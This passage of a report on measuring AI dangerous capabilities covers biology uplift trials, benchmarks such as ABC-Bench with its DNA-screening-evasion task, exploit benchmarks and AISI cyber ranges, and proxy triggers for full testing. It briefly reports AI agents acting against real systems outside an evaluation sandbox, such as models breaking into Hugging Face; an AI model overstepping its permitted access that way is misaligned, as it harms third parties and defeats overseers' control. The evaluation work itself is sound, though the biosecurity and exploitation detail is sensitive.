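odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The 1.42 from the laboratory trial is a risk ratio, and the 4.16 from the on-screen study is an odds ratio. An odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the risk ratio for the same data. In the cell-culture task, for example, the risk ratio was 1.25 and the odds ratio was 1.79.

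A starting accuracy of 5% means the odds of a correct answer are 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18%. That is 3.6 times the original accuracy, so "4.16 times more accurate" overstates the result. Converting the ends of the interval the same way gives about 2.4 to 5.3, which slightly overlaps the trial's 0.74 to 2.62.

The maximum possible risk ratio also depends on how often people succeed without AI. If 55% succeed without it, as they did at cell culture, the ratio can't exceed 1.8 even if everyone with AI succeeds. In a test where 5% of answers are right without help, it could reach 20. Multipliers from easy and hard tasks therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

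Even after these corrections, AI probably helped people more with answering questions on a screen than with laboratory work. The two findings don't conflict, since one concerns the accuracy of answers and the other whether a living culture survived or a virus appeared. The comparison suggests that a high VCT score is good evidence that a model helps with problems like those on the VCT, but much weaker evidence that it helps with laboratory work.

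### Skill that can't be written down

The traditional explanation for the gap is *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly beside someone experienced. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately depends on feel. If novices get stuck because they lack this know-how, better text won't help them much, and a written benchmark will overstate the danger however good its questions are.

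Some of the trial's results support this. Participants in both groups said the most helpful resource was YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work. The AI group also lost some faith in the models between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

The cell-culture result suggests the opposite. Experts had expected this task to be hard because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. AI also seemed to help most with this task. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on inexperience as a safeguard, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial suggests that motivated students can teach themselves at least one such skill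 in eight weeks.

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, makes a different argument based on long chains of steps. If a project has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole project succeeds less than 1% of the time. An AI that made one step certain would only double that, to about 1.6%.

The result is much more worrying if AI helps a little with every step. Suppose it raised each of the seven chances by a factor of 1.42, the trial's pooled estimate, from 50% to 71%. The chance of completing the project would rise from 0.8% to about 9%, more than eleven times as high. Neither calculation is a forecast, because real steps aren't independent, as the trial's results show. But small improvements at every step could add up to a large one, so the AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is more important than it first appears.

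### Novices who couldn't get the best out of the models

Perhaps the models had enough knowledge, but the participants were bad at drawing it out, a skill that model testers call elicitation. A benchmark question contains all the relevant details in the right vocabulary, while a beginner may not know which details matter.

The on-screen study is the strongest evidence for this. Novices with AI scored 27.7% on the VCT, about 16 points below the 43.8% that o3, one of the models they could use, had scored by itself. Zhang and colleagues also found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

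Two-thirds of VCT questions include an image. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though the models could have examined photographs of failed experiments. All participants had received four hours of training in using AI. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes for METR that such trials could underestimate what the models make possible because people may be slow to learn how to use them. A determined attacker could spend months learning to use them better.

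Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and they take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. This evidence is weak because the results are also compatible with a substantial benefit. Each standard step up in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval of 0.71 to 2.73. People who are struggling may also ask the AI more questions, which would hide any benefit.

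### Wrong advice

Joe Torres, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Beginners are badly placed to notice these errors, because reliably spotting them takes the knowledge they lack.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes an analysis of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks that researchers from SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026. The analysis focused on molecular cloning, the one task where the AI group did slightly worse. Before starting the bench work, participants had to choose a suitable method and pick the right materials from a list. Both choices can be made at a computer, so tacit knowledge shouldn't have mattered.

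In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people in the AI group counted as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 then completed the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for a mix of right and wrong materials. The researchers checked what people had used in their last attempt and found that 27 had used the wrong materials and another 4 the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did.

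Of the 65 people in the AI group who failed at cloning, 17 never requested any materials, 31 followed a plan that couldn't work, and 17 had a workable plan but failed at the bench work. Bad planning was therefore the most common cause, but more than half of the people who requested materials and had a workable plan also failed.

If the 31 had followed a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory, as the overlap between tasks suggests. Still, it shows how much a few wrong answers could have lowered the AI group's completion rate.

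Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on questions about cloning, but the models gave poor advice about cloning. The benchmark overstated how well they would answer novices' questions on the subject, so poor manual skill can't explain the whole gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts badly. A benchmark made of prompts written by real novices might predict uplift better than one made of experts' questions, and it would still cost far less to run than a trial.

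Errors of this kind are also the part of the gap most likely to shrink, because developers can make a model better at checking a DNA sequence but can't improve users' manual skill. If wrong advice was a major cause of the trial's modest result, that result may hold only for the models of 2025. It will hold for longer if tacit skill was the main obstacle. The transcripts support the first explanation for cloning. They provide little evidence about virus production, where success was nearly as rare, so both explanations are probably partly right.

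### What forecasters expected

The results surprised most of the people whose job is to anticipate such things. Before they came out, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists estimated how many participants would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median answers:

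| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work was to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups are uncertain.

The trial firmly refutes only one of the forecasters' two predictions. They expected 27% of novices with AI to finish, which was clearly too high: only 4 of 77 did, so the true rate is unlikely to be much above 13%. They also expected AI to roughly double the success rate, from 12% to 27%, a ratio of 2.25. The trial's interval for that ratio runs up to 2.62, so a doubling now looks less likely but hasn't been ruled out.

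After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters reconsidered the risk that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. A major outbreak meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they put the risk at 0.7%.

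These answers roughly show how much weight informed people give this kind of evidence. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would make them about twice as worried. They evidently think much of the risk depends on things these trials don't measure, such as how many people want to cause an outbreak and whether they could obtain the materials.

### Novices or experts

A common objection to both studies is that they tested novices, when past biological attackers have often been scientists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training, and the FBI concluded that a senior US Army biodefense researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Someone with partial expertise may be stuck on only one or two problems, know how to ask about them, and recognize a wrong answer. Such a person should benefit from AI sooner than a novice.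 If so, by the time a trial detects uplift in novices, AI may have been helping more dangerous people for some time.

The main argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one American in a million wanted to cause a pandemic, the country would have more than 300 such people, but the expected number among the roughly 200,000 Americans with biology doctorates would be 0.2. Malicious intent may be more common in one group than the other, and each expert is far more likely to succeed. But if enough novices try, the chance that one of them succeeds can still be greater than the chance that an expert does.

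The two kinds of uplift need different trials, and so far most of the laboratory evidence concerns novices. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that its Opus and Mythos models also helped people with PhDs write virology protocols faster and better than they could with the internet alone, but that every protocol still contained errors that would have made it fail. The models also tended to encourage experts' unworkable ideas.

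Testing experts in the lab will be harder. Success is harder to define when the work is new, and experts range from new postdocs to professors with 20 years of experience, so randomly chosen groups would have to be large to be comparable. Researchers could instead have each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, and compare the results. In a piece published by METR, Righetti calls on researchers to start piloting such designs now, because the most serious threats involve skilled teams attempting work that no standard protocol covers.

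For danger-adjacent benchmarks, the distinction affects what a score is likely to predict. The VCT's questions read like messages from one virologist to another, so a model's score probably better predicts how much the model would help a virologist than how much it would help a novice. Companies and journalists nevertheless usually cite the score in discussions of novices. Nobody has yet tested this prediction in a laboratory.

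### Trials with newer models

Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026, but its results don't seem to have appeared yet, so the evidence about current models is indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they think future trials could find more uplift. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw data from routine experiments, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. These tasks are closer than tidy exam questions to what a beginner needs help with, but OpenAI tested models on them, not people.

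Researchers would need uplift results for several models of different ability to estimate directly how benchmark scores relate to uplift. The Active Site trial provides only one result, for a group of strong models that participants could switch between. This result can show that a prediction was too high, but not whether models with higher scores give more help.

Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers run on every new model. He writes that the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for creating the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Finding people able to run a trial is a bigger obstacle than money, since this one took four people more than a year. Four leading models came out while it was under way. At two trials a year, collecting ten results would take five years, and the models in the first trial would be long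 obsolete by the last. Testing a weak and a strong model in the same trial would be quicker, though each additional group would need its own participants.

Forecasters who knew the 2025 results expected gradual change. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. This time their predictions may be too low, because benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected, as Parry and colleagues note. A repeat with about 76 people in each group would easily detect a jump to 40% but would probably miss a rise from 5% to 11%.

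## How close a harmless task can come to a dangerous one

Active Site could let novices try to produce a virus because the virus was harmless. The result is relevant to biological weapons only if a dangerous virus would have been about as hard to produce.

A *stand-in task* is a harmless task that evaluators choose because it has the same difficult steps as a dangerous one. They change whatever could cause harm, usually the material, the victim or the scale. For example, they might replace a pathogen with a harmless microbe, or a real company's network with a practice one.

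A stand-in fails when making the task safe removes the difficulty that was stopping people from doing the dangerous one. Someone who prints convincing theater money has shown skill in artwork and color matching. But the main obstacles for forgers are the special paper and security features of real banknotes, which theater money doesn't need.

Whether a change matters also depends on the attacker. A task that starts with all the materials on the bench removes an obstacle that a novice would face but a state laboratory would not. Evaluators therefore have to specify which attacker's difficulties a stand-in is meant to reproduce before anyone can judge it.

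Harmless tasks can also be easier because they are common. Routine laboratory procedures have commercial kits and detailed published protocols, but a dangerous version may have no protocol.

### Biology tasks that a computer can grade

Researchers at SecureBio and Active Site built *ABC-Bench*, which major AI companies use. It brings tests closer to dangerous biological work while keeping them on a computer. The team set out seven design principles. Tests should measure dual-use skills while revealing as little hazardous information as possible, and they should let models work as agents with tools. Together, the tasks should cover varied skills and follow the steps of a path to harm. Scoring should be objective, and fast enough to keep up with new models. The benchmark should also include human baselines that specify exactly who the humans were.

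The benchmark has three tasks. In Fragment Design, an agent designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join into a longer sequence. In Liquid Handling Robot, the agent programs a robot to join such pieces. Screening Evasion is closer to misuse, since it tests whether an agent could get an order past the checks that DNA suppliers run for dangerous sequences. The team did not publish this task's prompt.

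Each model did each task ten times. The scores run from 0 to 1, give partial credit and leave out refused attempts.

| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (over half refused) | over 90% refused | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (over half refused) | all refused | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (over half refused) | all refused | 0.90 |
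| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | all refused | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Human experts (average) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The models did best on the two tasks with well-documented methods and worst on Screening Evasion, which has no published protocol. This is what one would expect if harmless tasks overstate how well models do at hazardous ones. Among the four models that answered most Screening Evasion questions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored lowest on that task but highest on Fragment Design. An evaluator who used Fragment Design as a proxy for Screening Evasion would have ranked the weakest of the four first, although four models are too few to show how often that would happen.

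The refusals are also a problem. Three of the newer models refused the Screening Evasion prompt on every attempt, even though it concealed its purpose. A harmless task can evidently be so close to the dangerous one that safety training makes a model refuse it. Developers can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, but outsiders often have no access to one.

The human experts had doctorates in a relevant field or equivalent experience, and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours for each task, without AI, and spent 175 hours on the benchmark in total. Every agent beat the median expert, but the median expert's score could be very low. On Fragment Design, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75 and beat only seven of the 12 experts, so the other five must have scored about 0.75 or more. Those five scores account for nearly all of the group's average of 0.33, so the remaining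 seven experts, who include the median, must have scored close to zero.

Every task was a coding problem, which allowed a computer to grade the answers but also tested people on their programming. Some of the experts made programming errors, and a biologist would ordinarily do this job with dedicated design software or by hand. The comparison therefore probably overstates the models' ability relative to experts.

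Multiplying the three scores would not give a valid estimate of a model's chance of completing a whole path to harm. A score of 0.78 with partial credit could mean that the model succeeded completely 78% of the time, or that it got most of the way every time and never succeeded. The three tasks also leave out other steps on the path.

The team checked the robot task in a laboratory. A human assistant gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions from a commercial kit and webcam pictures of the robot, told it where the materials were, and passed back error messages until the model's program ran. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. This was better than the results in simulation, so in this case the simulation understated what the model could do, perhaps because agents working alone didn't always check their programs. However, three successes out of three are compatible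 with a true success rate as low as 29%, and the DNA was a test piece supplied with the kit.

A robot task also reproduces the difficulties an attacker would face using a robot instead of pipetting by hand. That difference may shrink as automation spreads. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes BioMARS, a system in which AI agents and a two-armed robot grew cells about as well as people do by hand.

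### Harmless viruses

Harmless viruses are probably the most realistic stand-in for laboratory work with pathogens, but some preserve more of the difficulty than others. A harmless virus that grows in animal cells, as human pathogens do, requires much of the same handling. A *phage*, a virus that infects bacteria, is usually safer and easier to grow, but a phage task skips animal cell culture, one of the three core tasks in the Active Site trial.

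Phage design is also a stand-in for the design of new viruses. Researchers used Evo models to make 16 working phages, which showed that AI can help design a complete, viable virus. The review points out that designing a viable organism is different from designing a hazardous one. A dangerous virus would also need traits such as the ability to spread between people and cause disease, and a phage experiment can't show whether a model could design those. No published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen and then tested it in a laboratory.

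Developers' choice of training data can also make a harmless task a worse proxy for the dangerous one. Evo 2's developers left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data, so its success with phages is weak evidence of what it could do with a human virus. Other researchers later gave the model a modest ability with one human virus by training it further on the kind of data that had been left out. A phage test would not have revealed the original gap or the later change.

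### Measuring the distance between tasks

So far, evaluators have mostly judged by eye whether a stand-in is close enough. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it. In their example, each task gets ratings on 18 features, such as its complexity, the chemistry it requires and how easily others could detect it. If two tasks have ratings a and b, and each feature has a weight w, their similarity is

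S = Σ(w × a × b) / [Σ(w × a) × Σ(w × b)]

Researchers would measure uplift on pairs of tasks, starting with similar pairs, and check whether the result on one task predicts the result on the other. Once a proxy had predicted results on similar tasks well enough, they could extend the findings to less similar tasks, including the dangerous one. The suggested standard is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. R² is the share of the variation in new results that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

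An R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The typical error would be 13% smaller than if the evaluator had guessed the average for every model. If models' proxy and target results both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, flagging the top tenth of models on the proxy would catch about a third of the top tenth on the target. To catch 90% of that top tenth on the target, an evaluator would have to flag roughly 60% of all models.

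The minimum correlation recommended in the proposal's appendix is even lower, at 0.25 (an R² of about 0.06). For comparison, the median correlation between pairs of benchmarks in Epoch AI's data was 0.73. That figure is for models' scores rather than uplift, but it suggests that even a minimum of 0.5 is easy to meet.

The weakest part of the plan is the step from near neighbors to the untested target. Suppose a proxy correlates at 0.5 with a neighboring task, and that task correlates at 0.5 with the target. The correlation between proxy and target could then be anything from −0.5 to 1. If both correlations were 0.9, it would have to be at least 0.62. Neighboring tasks are therefore useful only if every correlation between the proxy and the target is strong, and nobody can measure the last one without running the dangerous task.

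The target also differs systematically from its neighbors, because evaluators choose the neighbors for being harmless. The proposal's worked example compares designing a way to make a harmless protein with planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. Their ratings differ by at most 0.2 on the first 14 features, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four that describe risk. Prediction carries over to the target only if those four features don't affect how much AI helps. That is doubtful, because one of them is how detectable the activity is, and having to avoid detection makes most projects harder.

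In the example, these two tasks have a similarity of 0.78 and the proxy has an 88% chance of being valid, but Vaccaro and colleagues assumed the parameters that link the two numbers. With the same parameters, two tasks with no similarity would still give a 68% chance of a valid proxy, so similarity makes little difference in this example. The similarity formula also needs revision, because doubling every weight halves the result.

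Measuring uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it creates a further problem. If nobody can do a task unaided, the ratio is infinite, and a single infinite value makes the correlation impossible to calculate. This could easily happen with the most dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues say the details still need empirical testing, but there is little data to test them on yet. They list nine public uplift results on harmful tasks, and only one study released its data.

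Researchers could still test the central assumption safely by taking a range of harmless tasks, setting aside the hardest or most unusual ones, and checking whether performance on the rest predicts performance on those. Some of the data for this already exists in cybersecurity.

### Attacking a copy

Cybersecurity researchers can get much closer to the target capability than biologists can, because they can make a harmless copy of a company's network, whereas a copy of a pathogen is still a pathogen. The copied network can run the same software as the original without holding anyone's data. Evaluators can cut it off from the outside world, let a model attack it, then wipe it and start again.

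The isolation has to work, however. Like the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, some agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, acted against real systems. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), they used internet access that the institute had given them to match a real attacker's tools. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls, and resumed most testing around the start of October. Cutting internet access is safer, but it removes a tool that real attackers have.

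Cybersecurity tests come in three main formats. Capture-the-flag exercises such as Cybench are self-contained puzzles, usually with deliberately planted flaws. They keep some of the technical reasoning but leave out most of the scale and complexity of real software. Exploit-building tests use real flaws in real programs. A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack, deciding each step itself.

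*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest exploit-building test, with 898 real flaws. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript), and 193 are in the core of the Linux operating system. The model receives a flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to turn the flaw into a working attack. The model must still do one of the hardest parts of hacking, but it doesn't have to find the flaw.

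Four models have scores on both ExploitGym and AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. The Decoder reported the AISI scores. Two of the four models also have results on The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, undefended company network.

| Model | Expert capture-the-flag | ExploitGym, defenses off | ExploitGym, defenses on | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
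| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 120 (13.4%) | 21 (2.3%) | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 157 (17.5%) | 45 (5.0%) | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 54 (6.0%) | 3 (0.3%) | no result |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 7 (0.8%) | 0 | no result |

The range results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which used a newer version of Mythos Preview than the institute's earlier reports. Mythos was also the first model to complete every task in Cybench, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

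The capture-the-flag scores correctly separate the two strongest models from the other two, but they are a poor measure of how far apart the models are. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are less than four points apart on the puzzles, yet GPT-5.4 built nearly eight times as many working exploits, partly because Opus 4.7 often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. Its lower count may reflect its persistence more than its skill, and a user who told it to keep trying might get better results.

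The defenses matter even more. Wang, Schiller and colleagues first ran ExploitGym with standard protections off, then turned them on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. With the protections off, GPT-5.4 had about a third as many successes as Mythos Preview, but only a fifteenth as many with them on. Switching the defenses off had removed much of the difficulty that separates the best model from the rest, so an evaluator who saw only the easier version would have overrated GPT-5.4 as an attacker.

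The results also depend on the scoring rule, which counts a success only if the model used the flaw it was given. Models often broke in through a different one. Counting every break-in raises Mythos Preview's total from 157 to 226 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 210, which narrows the gap between them from 37 to 16. The stricter rule allows a cleaner comparison of skill at a set task, but the looser count seems more relevant for judging danger, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw works.

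ExploitGym also allows a rough version of the distance test. Mythos Preview succeeded on 20.6% of the flaws in ordinary programs, against 13.7% for GPT-5.5. Its lead was almost the same in V8, at 20.5% to 14.6%. But in the Linux kernel, the hardest of the three for most models, GPT-5.5 led by 11.4% to 6.2%. A researcher who had validated the ordinary-program tasks against V8 would have expected Mythos Preview to lead in the kernel too. Chance could just about explain the reversal, but it illustrates how a proxy can predict results on a similar task and fail on a slightly more distant one.

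Old flaws may also be easier for models because write-ups of them appear in the training data. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this newer OpenAI model scored 100% on another test, ExploitBench, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Memorization could explain the drop, but so could harder flaws in the new version.

### The December 2026 range result

Zero Energy is the hardest range AISI had built by the end of 2026. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research systems. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planted route to the goal, and its security is much stronger. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

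On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The gap between the two models had been much smaller on narrower tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual network-attack challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. Their scores were 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 52% and 51% on evading detection. Someone who saw only these scores would probably have expected Sol to solve Zero Energy at least occasionally.

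Task length is part of the explanation. If an attack has 30 steps and a model that cannot retry succeeds at each one 94% of the time, it completes the attack only about 16% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack about 74% of the time. Real models can retry, so this example exaggerates the effect, but small differences on short tasks can still become large ones on long tasks. AISI's own short tasks can no longer measure those differences among the best models, since Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time.

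The result also depends on the test conditions, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes. The models' safeguards were off. The network's machines had automated protection, but no security staff or AI system was watching for and responding to intruders. AISI had also turned off one standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation.

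A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though they had no login details. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that starting inside a network is quite different from breaking into it. AISI plans to test future versions from both inside and outside.

The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these differences. GPT-6 Astra's median run took nearly 43 hours, which would give a competent security team plenty of time to notice the attack. Irregular's low scores for evading detection also suggest that defenders would make the task harder. A model doesn't need stealth on a range without defenders, much as someone working with a harmless virus doesn't need to get a dangerous one past a supplier's checks.

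Other conditions made the test harder than many real attacks, since the models had no internet access and no human to steer them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The NCSC says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or avoid a capable security team. But the agency considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves.

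GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which shows that it is reliable on this network, with a true success rate of at least about 74%. The result doesn't show how it would do on other networks, because AISI did all 12 runs on this one.

Failure on a range can also be hard to interpret. An earlier version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range about attacking industrial equipment. AISI explained that the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first, so the failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Long, realistic tasks preserve more of the difficulty of a real attack, but a model that fails at an early step never reaches the later ones. Evaluators can also start some runs partway through to test the later steps.

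Even a good range does not fully test the most serious target capabilities. OpenAI sets its "Critical" threshold at a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. Zero Energy tests the second ability fairly directly, though with one target and no defenders, and is much weaker evidence about the first. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in various targets, but not in fully hardened ones.

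### What has happened to real software

Cybersecurity also has records of real flaws and attacks, which biology lacks. The technology site Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

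Benchmarks had been measuring models' ability to find flaws for years, and the rise in recorded flaws is good evidence that this ability carries over to real software. The rise is weaker evidence of danger, since many of the people finding and reporting flaws are trying to fix them.

If the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held at 1.4%, the number they exploit has roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026, because the total is much larger. The harm could have grown by much more or much less than that, since some of these flaws may have led to little damage and others to a great deal.

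The steady share doesn't show that exploiting flaws is still difficult, either. Attackers need only a few flaws that work well, and they may ignore thousands of others that they could use. With standard defenses on, Mythos Preview exploited 5% of the flaws in ExploitGym, but those flaws came from important software and often from lists of serious bugs, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 1.4%. The share also includes only exploitation that someone has noticed, and attackers have had less time to use the newest flaws.

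To test whether exploit-building scores predict real attacks, evaluators would need more detailed records. For each flaw, they could compare how long attackers took to exploit it with how soon a publicly available model could have done so. If attackers began exploiting flaws more quickly after each jump in the models' scores, especially the kinds of flaws the models had just learned to exploit, that would be much stronger evidence than the yearly totals.

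## Using proxy scores to decide when a model needs full testing

Developers release models too often to run a trial like Active Site's on each one, but a computer can cheaply mark a model's answers to WMDP or LAB-Bench. Many developers therefore plan to test in two stages. They run proxies on every new model, often several times during training, and run an expensive hazardous evaluation only when a proxy score passes a set level, called the *trigger*.

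Using a proxy score to decide whether a model needs full testing is easier than using it to predict uplift, because the score only has to show whether the model is far enough from the target capability to skip the full test.

### Setting the trigger

If the trigger is too high, a dangerous model will skip the full test. If it is too low, the developer will pay for full tests of harmless models. Let M be the extra loss from missing a dangerous model instead of catching it. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning a full test of a safe model and any delay to its release. If p is the chance that a model with a given score has the target capability, skipping the full test has an expected cost of p × M, and running it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Running it is the better choice whenever

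p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm costs $2 million and a miss costs $98 million, the developer should run the full test on any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous.

To turn that chance into a score, the developer has to estimate the proxy score at which models acquire the target capability. Suppose the best guess is 70 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10 points because the relationship between the proxy and the capability is uncertain. On a bell curve, the 2% point is about 2.05 standard deviations below the average, which puts the trigger at 49 or 50.

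Models also improve between tests, through further training or better tools. If the developer expects a gain of 6 points before the next test, with a standard deviation of 4, the trigger has to be lower:

trigger = 70 − 6 − 2.05 × √(10² + 4²) ≈ 42

| Change to the example | Trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 42 |
| Expected gain of 3 points, because tests are more frequent | 45 |
| A miss costs ten times as much | 33 |
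| Half the uncertainty about where danger begins | 51 |

If a miss cost ten times as much, the score that triggers full testing would fall by only nine points, so developers don't need a precise estimate of what an epidemic would cost. Halving the uncertainty about the proxy would raise that score by about as much, and models scoring between 42 and 51 would no longer need a $2 million test. That saving is a practical reason to fund research on how proxies relate to their targets.

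The expected gain is probably the hardest number to estimate. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, but the newer GPT-6 Astra solved it reliably. A developer who plans for a typical gain will set the trigger too high to catch a jump that large.

The formula also assumes that the full test is accurate, but Active Site's trial, for example, would probably have missed a doubling in the odds of success. When a full test is that likely to miss a real effect, a developer whose model has a high proxy score may do better to add safeguards immediately.

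### A template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers whose models are well behind the best ones. A developer using it treats a model as safe from catastrophic misuse only if three conditions hold:

- The model scores below a general-capability threshold on ordinary tests such as MMLU and programming exercises.
- It scores below "pre-hazard" thresholds on cheap tests related to danger. The examples are ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench for biology, and eyeballvul or Cybench for cybersecurity.
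- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

BioLP-bench tests whether a model can find the mistake in an altered laboratory protocol, and eyeballvul tests whether it can find flaws in code. METR leaves the thresholds blank but supplies reference scores. On ProtocolQA, human experts score 79% and GPT-4o scores 57.4%. On BioLP-bench, experts score 38.4% and GPT-4o scores 20%. The developer is supposed to set its thresholds well below both, because, as METR concedes, simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities".

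The combination is sensible because the general threshold may still catch a strong model that the hazard benchmarks miss. The condition on training data covers small specialist models, which could be dangerous despite mediocre scores on everything else.

A model that fails any condition goes through a full capability evaluation. The developer repeats the evaluation whenever a model has at least four times the *effective compute* of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months, since people find ways to get more out of an existing model. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as more computation. Before the next evaluation is due, the developer uses scaling laws to forecast how much more training would take a model past the thresholds.

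METR also suggests that more advanced developers publish two sets of scores. "Early warning thresholds" are scores below which the developer is confident that a model isn't dangerous, and "hazardous capability indicators" are the scores it would expect from a dangerous model. In the invented example, these would be 42 and 70. Publishing both would show outsiders how much margin the developer had allowed.

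### What companies use as triggers

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Several of these frameworks describe a light round of testing that can lead to a fuller one.

| Company | What leads to fuller testing |
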